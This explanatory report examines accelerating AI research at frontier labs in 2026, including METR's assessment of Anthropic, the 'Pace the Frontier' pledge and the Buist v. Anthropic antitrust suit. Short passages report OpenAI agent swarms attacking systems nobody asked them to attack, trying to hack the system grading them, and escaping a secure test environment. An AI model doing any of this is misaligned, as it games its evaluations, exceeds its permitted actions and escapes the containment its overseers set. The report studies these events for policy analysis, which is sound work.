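The most detailed evidence on the research stage comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed some fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

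METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

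*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

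METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

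Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. If that was the aim, Anthropic believes its rivals could use what it knows, which is some evidence that they can catch up.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from training. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to

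(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by four, progress speeds up about 2.1 times with the same research compute, and four times if research compute also rises fourfold. A company has good reason to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit AI for this extra compute, since Anthropic would have bought some of it because of AI's effect on productivity. How much of the acceleration depends on compute matters for the balance of power, because rivals can see a chip purchase more easily than an idea, and a supplier can refuse to sell chips.

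Doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better software is only one source of progress, so software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, research labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

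Suppose software supplied between half and two thirds of progress before AI sped it up. By the same arithmetic, going from twice the old pace to four times would require raising the labour multiplier from about 6–9 to about 30–50, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. A company might manage this by running many more copies of a better model. Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But diminishing returns could slow it well before then, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which will happen.

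Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold in the company's safety policy is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that private version.

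METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic then warned in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, in a second amendment, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anyone relying on Anthropic's public statements would have learned of the acceleration months late.

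Released models are also a poor guide to whether AI progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models can argue that there was a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. The evidence for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Rivals who judge a competitor by its products may therefore not notice when that competitor starts to pull ahead.

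OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents a day.

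OpenAI's figures measure completed tasks and METR's measure the rate of improvement, so they cannot show which company is ahead. But they suggest that at least two leading firms are automating their research at the same time. If those firms speed up about equally, they may continue to restrain each other while everyone without such systems falls further behind.

### What a six-month lead is worth

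Observers usually describe a lead in AI in months, which can be misleading when research speeds up. Suppose that efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, grows sixfold a year. A developer that is *t* years ahead is then more efficient by a factor of

6^(*kt*),

where *k* is the speed of research compared with the normal pace. At the normal pace a six-month lead is worth √6, or about 2.4 times. When research runs twice as fast, the same six months are worth 6 times, and when it runs four times as fast they are worth 36 times.

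| Pace of research | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| Four times as fast | 6 times | 36 times | 1,296 times |

A follower that stayed six months behind would therefore lose ground as research accelerated. To keep the gap at 2.4 times, it would have to cut the lag to three months when the pace of research doubled, and to about six weeks when the pace doubled again.

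This assumes that the leader and follower speed up together. If only the leader doubles its pace, a six-month lead becomes a nearly 15-fold efficiency gap after one year. An observer might report a nine-month lag, because the leader would have been at the follower's current level nine months earlier. But at its slower pace, the follower would need eighteen months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

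A developer with a 36-fold lead in efficiency is not 36 times as powerful as its rival. Large gains in efficiency may produce only modest gains on some tasks, and a follower with six times as much computing power can make up for a sixfold disadvantage in efficiency. METR's doubling refers to an index of benchmark scores, which corresponds only loosely to efficiency in this example. Even so, a steady lag in months is not good evidence that the balance between those who control AI is stable.

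### How followers have caught up

Rivals have often matched a leading model quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly in mathematics and coding, and let anyone download its weights. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still only some months behind the leading models.

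The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Falling prices help outsiders more than any promise of restraint from the leaders. But the models that outsiders can use cheaply are only as good as what the leaders had a year or two ago, and would be a weak defence against someone using much better new ones.

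Staff carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. A company can make its employees promise secrecy, but it cannot easily stop them from using their judgement about which ideas are worth trying after they leave. Automating research would reduce this spread of knowledge, because an AI system that does research cannot resign and join a competitor. If a few hundred people with access to the best internal models replaced a much larger research staff, competitors would also have fewer people to hire away.

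Physical supplies limit how fast a leader can advance. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A better chip designed by AI still has to be manufactured. If Tadepalli is right about the importance of research compute, these delays would slow software progress too.

But a shortage of chips can also protect a leader that bought them first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion in October and expected it to need more. Few firms could match that spending. A follower with good ideas but no chips cannot run the experiments needed to turn those ideas into a better model.

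The record of followers catching up is encouraging, but it comes mostly from years when people did most of the research and companies released their best models fairly soon. Followers could study a released model, hire people who had worked on it, and buy similar chips. If a leader kept its best model for internal research, rivals couldn't study it and would have fewer chances to hire people who had worked on it, so computing power would be their main way to catch up.

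### Why a permanent prize defeats ordinary deterrence

A patient firm keeps to a cartel agreement because the other members can punish it later if it cheats. If one holder of advanced AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals could no longer punish it, so they would have to stop it before it gained that advantage.

Suppose *n* equal holders have agreed on a limit. If all of them keep it, each can expect 1/*n* of the total value of the future. A holder that breaks the limit wins everything, unless the others stop it, in which case it gets nothing. If *s* is the chance that they stop it, breaking the limit is worth 1 − *s* on average. Each holder does at least as well by holding back if

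1/*n* ≥ 1 − *s*, or *s* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two holders need a 50% chance of stopping a violator, three need 67%, four need 75% and ten need 90%. The cartel condition had the same form, with the weight on future profits in place of *s*. Patience was enough to sustain a cartel, but it doesn't help here, because a holder that cares more about the future values both its share of that future and owning all of it more, in the same proportion.

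This illustration rests on strong assumptions. The holders are identical and care only about their expected share. The winner gains exactly what the others lose, a violator that fails loses only its own share, and no one expects anyone else to break the limit first. Citizens have no share, so they could end up with nothing even if every holder kept to the limit.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a violator that fails also suffers an extra loss as large as the whole prize, the threshold for two holders falls from 50% to 25%. The danger of the technology can also lower the threshold. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developer would be most likely to lose control of it. If an unstopped violator had a 30% chance of losing control and ending up with nothing, two holders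 would need only a 29% chance of stopping one another.

Promises do little to lower the threshold. Patell and Guest note that a state with aggressive aims could act with restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. A promise would be credible only if breaking it carried a penalty larger than everything such a state hoped to gain. Damage to its reputation would probably not be enough, because other countries can punish a broken promise only if they keep some power to. Leaders and their aims can also change. Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help while rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leader would use it against them, since each doubt reduces what they expect to lose by waiting.

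The chance of stopping a violator depends on whether the others notice in time and can act, by sabotage if necessary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power, which could help the others notice a violation.

A holder that fears the others will break the limit needs a higher chance of being stopped before it is deterred. Suppose one of two holders thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will break the limit and win, and that moving first would prevent this. Holding back is then worth only 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3, so it takes a 70% chance of being stopped to deter the holder. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer that everyone hold back but race if they expect others to race. AI companies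 may already reason this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October share filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not slow down alone.

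## The September 2026 pledge to slow AI and the antitrust suit against it

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, four American competitors in advanced AI, said publicly that their industry should slow down. A company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it, and a joint promise was the obvious way to avoid this. Six days later, four of their customers sued, claiming the promise was an illegal conspiracy against people who pay for AI.

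### From a staff petition to a public pledge

Employees asked for a slowdown before their chief executives did. By the end of July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also spoken of a need to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

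Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took up the petition's phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and had tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

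Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early, because models were then too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone in interesting ways, and researchers would have had little to study. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models show the problems that researchers need to understand.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew that the second step could break antitrust law, and suggested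 that the American government mediate, or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, all agreed publicly on the same day. They gave up little by agreeing. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked every company to pause its largest training runs for six months, and he announced his own AI company less than four months later. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) notes that no company paused in response, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

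OpenAI was bolder than Anthropic about the law. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The companies could expect little help from President Donald Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

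### What had changed by December

In October, Anthropic kept its only unconditional promise by giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Evaluators can find out how fast a company is developing AI, but they do not slow it down.

The second step needs an actual limit, and the companies had announced none by early December. Amodei's figures suggest how strict it would have to be. If dangerous swarms are 6 to 12 months away at the present pace, delaying them by a further one to two years would mean slowing development to between a fifth and a half of its present speed. Even half speed would be a large change, though if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025, it would only return the company to roughly its earlier pace.

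No public evidence points to a slowdown on that scale. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covered October, after the pledge, but that is too soon for a fair test because the models ready by then came mostly from earlier work. However, Anthropic's November announcement about its acceleration threshold relied partly on the models it expected to build next, so the company was not planning on much of a slowdown.

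The companies also kept releasing models and buying computing power. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 between September and December. Anthropic had made huge commitments to buy computing power and, by Mowshowitz's count, still had on hand $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. This spending meant that Anthropic could speed up again quickly if the pledge collapsed. It does not prove that Anthropic was insincere, because a company could use the added computing power to serve customers or study safety instead of training more capable models.

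None of this counts as defection, because the pledge set no shared limit for the companies to break. As in the three-actor example, this vagueness makes joint resistance unlikely. Altman could release a better model every month, and Amodei would have no agreed standard by which to object.

OpenAI did stop some work on its own. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Pausing to repair a known fault is less demanding than Amodei's proposal, under which a company would wait for safety research before any particular fault appeared. Still, the pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI evidently thought it could survive a short pause, but the risk of falling behind grows with the length of the pause.

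The share prospectus Anthropic published in late October was more guarded than the essay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators in the prospectus but makes every other part of pacing depend on the whole industry, and it plays down how much it would give up for safety. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to trust it over an essay. But a company that wants to sell shares also has a strong incentive to sound like an ordinary business.

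On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested a way to measure the gap between AI and people, but did not say how large the first permitted gap would be or who would stop a company that exceeded it.

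In an essay from earlier in 2026, which Felstead discusses, Anthropic's own policy institute wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The September pledge specified none of these. OpenAI's November proposal partly addressed what would lift a pause, by letting a company go further once it had shown that its safeguards were adequate, but it didn't specify who would judge them. The institute also wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, but the four leaders who spoke up in September all run US-owned companies.

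The absence of Chinese companies from the pledge matters even if every American company keeps it. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their present pace while American companies halve theirs, the gap closes in a year. It would close more slowly if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would have less to copy. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead, which seems to require Chinese developers to slow down too or American policy to hold them back.

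### Buist v. Anthropic

The customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who does the same.

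The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Two bakeries would break it by agreeing to bake fewer loaves, because the shortage would let both charge more. The plaintiffs in *Buist* apply the same reasoning to improvements in AI models. Subscribers pay every month partly because the model they use keeps getting better, and the plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if the four companies agree to improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

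The plaintiffs ask for an injunction, a court order that would end the alleged agreement, and for treble damages, three times the loss they can prove. If a jury decided that the slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, the loss would be $60 million and the award $180 million. American courts can also make any member of a conspiracy pay the whole sum, even a company that joined late or gained little.

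Proving damages of even $1 a month would be difficult. The plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the pledge, and the companies have gone on releasing better ones. The companies' best defence on damages is that the pledge changed nothing and so harmed no subscriber, but that argument would embarrass them by casting doubt on their commitment to safety. The injunction is a greater threat to pacing, because the plaintiffs could seek it before suffering any loss.

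The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' leaders. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they intended to.

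Asking about a waiver is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the plaintiffs claim, because companies that respect the law also ask whether a plan is legal. If courts treated the question as an admission of guilt, fewer companies would ask. But the plaintiffs are right that nobody had granted a waiver when the AI companies began to work together.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a Supreme Court decision, a judge can dismiss such a case early unless the plaintiffs describe facts that make an agreement plausible. Showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough, because competitors often respond in the same way to the same facts. Four chief executives who read about the same rogue agents might each conclude that the industry should slow down. But the plaintiffs can also point to an explicit invitation, replies within hours and private talks.

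It is less clear what the other three leaders accepted. Amodei proposed that companies negotiate limits later, with government support. When Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, he was talking about giving people confidence that AI is safe, which a company might do by sharing test results. The private talks may have covered no more than that. A court would need to know whether anyone discussed the speed of development. That information is in emails and minutes, which the plaintiffs can demand only if the case gets past its first stage.

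The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if profit-seeking companies were left to settle safety rules privately. People who are as worried about AI as Amodei is might therefore oppose an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

None of the four companies had commented by the day after the suit began. Defendants usually first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and federal antitrust cases commonly take many months to get past that stage. Until then, each company's lawyers have to advise on joint safety work without knowing how the court will view it.

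### Why safety is a difficult defence

American courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and may ask whether a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, are illegal *per se*. Plaintiffs challenging one of these need only prove that the agreement existed, and the companies may not argue that it did some good.

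Courts usually treat agreements among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, without weighing their justifications. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in June, before the pledge, that a joint pause has the same form, since rivals would promise one another to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. A court that took this view would not consider the evidence about botnets.

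The rule of reason might not protect the companies either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the country, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful in their field.

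Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still ruled against the engineers. The companies would have to rely on the size of the danger and persuade a judge that it was real.

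Antitrust authorities have acted before against competitors that agreed to slow a technology. In 1969 the American government sued the four largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over how well their diesel cars would clean exhaust gases. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had reported the others. In both cases the companies' agreement kept engineers from making a safer product. An AI slowdown could protect the public, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider whether it did.

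The Daimler case also shows how antitrust law deliberately makes agreements unstable. A member can gain immunity by reporting the others, and the others cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal contract. A private pact to slow AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, even though the law gives companies an incentive to leave.

Felstead may be too pessimistic. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the principle that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. But in that case, which concerned televised college football, the Supreme Court did inquire further, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. It still struck down the restriction under the rule of reason. AI companies might likewise persuade a court that their agreement is too unusual to condemn automatically. But they would find it harder to argue that their product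 cannot exist without an agreement, since they have sold it for years without one.

The companies could also attach a narrow restriction, called an ancillary restraint, to a plainly legal project. For example, companies that ran a joint testing laboratory might agree to keep each model there until its tests were finished. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the delay were necessary for the testing. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, asked the American authorities to clarify this doctrine. The doctrine would support a delay of a few weeks for tests much better than a general agreement to develop at half speed.

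The companies' risk depends on the design of the pact. Felstead examines a scheme by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They start again once they have dealt with the danger and met an agreed safety standard.

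| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view | Main weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can order pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another company's work | It depends on the auditor |
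| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, with a danger of per se condemnation | Members may cheat |
| A law requires companies to stop at a set level of capability | Largely disappears | Congress has to pass it |

A pause is more likely to hold if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for defection. Felstead points out that each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit should therefore prefer a vague, non-binding promise, much like the one the four leaders made in September.

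### What a waiver could and could not do

Legal uncertainty seems to have already limited joint safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. In an earlier article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Felstead suggested that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is a guess, and trade secrets would also explain the choice. But according to the International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to the American authorities, Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how companies can work together on safety standards.

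The easiest step would be new guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until the Biden administration withdrew them. ITIF objects in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the withdrawal removed important safe harbours, conditions under which companies could assume that the authorities would not take action against them. In 2026 the authorities asked for views on a replacement. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wants them to judge safety testing and common standards under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate.

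Restoring the old safe harbours would do little for the leading AI companies. The general one covered groups with a combined market share of up to 20%, and it excluded agreements that were illegal per se. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that Anthropic had 40% of the market for businesses' use of language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI had 27% and Google had 21%, so any two of them together would have been far above the limit.

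Guidance and promises from the federal authorities also bind only those authorities. If they told Anthropic that they did not intend to sue, the *Buist* plaintiffs or any state attorney general could still do so, though a judge might give some weight to the authorities' opinion. The narrow waiver Amodei asked for would therefore reduce the legal risk but not remove it, unless it came from someone with the power to grant immunity.

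Congress has that power, and has given the president a limited part of it. The Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and protects companies that follow these agreements from antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A president who calls limits on AI a conspiracy is unlikely to use the Act to approve an agreement to slow AI.

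Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at a given level of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law instead of conspiring with its rivals. Congress would also have to choose the level and someone to enforce it, both of which the companies have left out of their own proposals.

Some critics object to making joint safety work easier. An article in ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, a security partnership led by Anthropic, could be an illegal restraint of trade because about 40 powerful firms share technical information that outsiders do not get. The Justice Department holds that exchanging information can break the law even without price-fixing. Felstead partly shares this concern. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one, with conditions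 that stop them from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Telling restraint from a cartel or a lobbying campaign

By December, the companies had not begun to restrain one another. There was no limit, and they had not said what they would do to a company that violated one. The evaluators could later support mutual restraint by detecting violations, which companies must know about before they can punish them.

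The case for calling the pledge a cartel starts with how profitable slower progress could be. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on each new model and earns $2 billion a month from it until the next generation replaces it. If a new generation arrives every six months, the company earns $24 billion a year and spends $20 billion on development, for a profit of $4 billion. If all companies agree to release a new generation only once a year, the company still earns $24 billion but spends only $10 billion, for a profit of $14 billion. Customers pay the same amount for half as many improvements.

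The agreement would be hard to keep. A company could secretly spend $10 billion on an extra model, release it halfway through the year, and take up to $12 billion of sales from a single rival over the next six months. Customers could also switch to cheaper open-weight models from China, a possibility the example leaves out. Those models would look better each month that the American companies did not improve their own.

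The companies' behaviour so far does not fit a cartel well. Members of a cartel to slow AI would spend less on development, but Anthropic has committed to spending far more. They would also normally hide their agreement, and this pledge was public. But publicity is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems, because companies can signal to rivals through public statements as well as in secret meetings, and a company that expected an exemption would have less reason to hide. Amodei's remark that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage could reassure investors that the company can afford safety, or reassure rivals that everyone will keep their market position.

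The companies had different reasons to agree. Musk's company, which Brookings does not count among the significant players in the business market, stood to gain ground if the leaders slowed down. Anthropic had the largest share of that market and stood to gain from rules that kept the companies in their present order. The pledge could serve the self-interest of both, even if both also believed in the danger.

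A third view is that the companies want to influence regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. He said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar charge after Amodei said in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

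Part of this charge is true, because Amodei's essay does ask governments to impose Anthropic's first step on its competitors. It is harder to show that he wants the rules in order to protect Anthropic's profits. He has argued for regulation since at least 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, and he says this has brought him accusations of hype and regulatory capture. If the aim was to win over the present administration, the strategy has also gone badly. But a company can sincerely believe in the danger and also stand to profit from the remedy, and lawmakers can judge a proposed rule without settling which motive came first.

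Antitrust law treats lobbying very differently from a private pact. Under a doctrine from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways and truckers, competitors may jointly ask the government for rules that would harm their rivals. If Sacks is right, what the companies did was largely legal. They take a greater legal risk if they actually slow one another down.

On the evidence up to December, the pledge looks most like a joint appeal to governments, with some sharing of safety information, though later conduct could change that judgement. The danger Amodei describes begins inside the companies, where AI helps to build more AI, so a sincere agreement would limit internal research first and leave companies free to compete on price and service. If the companies delayed products but continued internal research at full speed, the public would get little protection and the *Buist* plaintiffs would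 have a much stronger case.

Another test is what happens when one company meets the safety standard before the others. Under a real safety agreement, that company could go ahead and take their customers, whereas members of a cartel would look for reasons to hold it back. Spending is also a test. Amodei says the time gained has to go into safety work, so companies should move computing power and staff from building more capable models to making them safe. A company that kept the savings instead would be behaving like the one in the example.

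The best test of the regulatory capture charge is whether the companies support rules that hurt them. For example, Anthropic could back a limit that it was about to reach before anyone else, with an enforcer it did not choose. The companies' private messages would help with all of these judgements, particularly if they show whether the talks Lehane disclosed were about test results or release dates.

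## Checking rivals' capabilities: embedded evaluators, shared scores and chips

A company that had promised to slow its research could break the promise for months before its rivals noticed, because its best models may never leave its own data centres. In the earlier example, two equal holders could deter each other only if each had at least a 50% chance of stopping a violator, which requires noticing the violation in time and then responding successfully. If responses work 80% of the time, a holder that notices 60% of violations stops 48% of them, which is slightly too few, but one that notices 65% stops 52%, which is enough.

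A cartel has the same weakness, since its members cheat when they can hide discounts. Verification, which lets one party check what another is building and whether it is keeping a promise not to build something, can therefore strengthen either kind of agreement. AI companies have begun to use outside evaluators and published scores, and researchers have proposed building verification into chips.

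| | Embedded evaluators | Shared scores | Chip hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree on | How well a model predicts text | How much computation a developer does, and of what kind |
| Who sees the raw evidence | The evaluator | The company, unless an outsider runs the test | A device attached to the chip |
| How a company could cheat | Narrow the evaluator's access | Change the test, or improve the model in other ways | Use hidden chips or tamper with the device |
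| What it could expose | Research methods | How far the company has got | The size and location of data centres |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Two companies have published figures | Mostly a design |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced such access for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

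Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If Anthropic and a rival agreed to slow down, the rival would most want to see those details.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the November assessment, but METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. METR had kept the right to disclose redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

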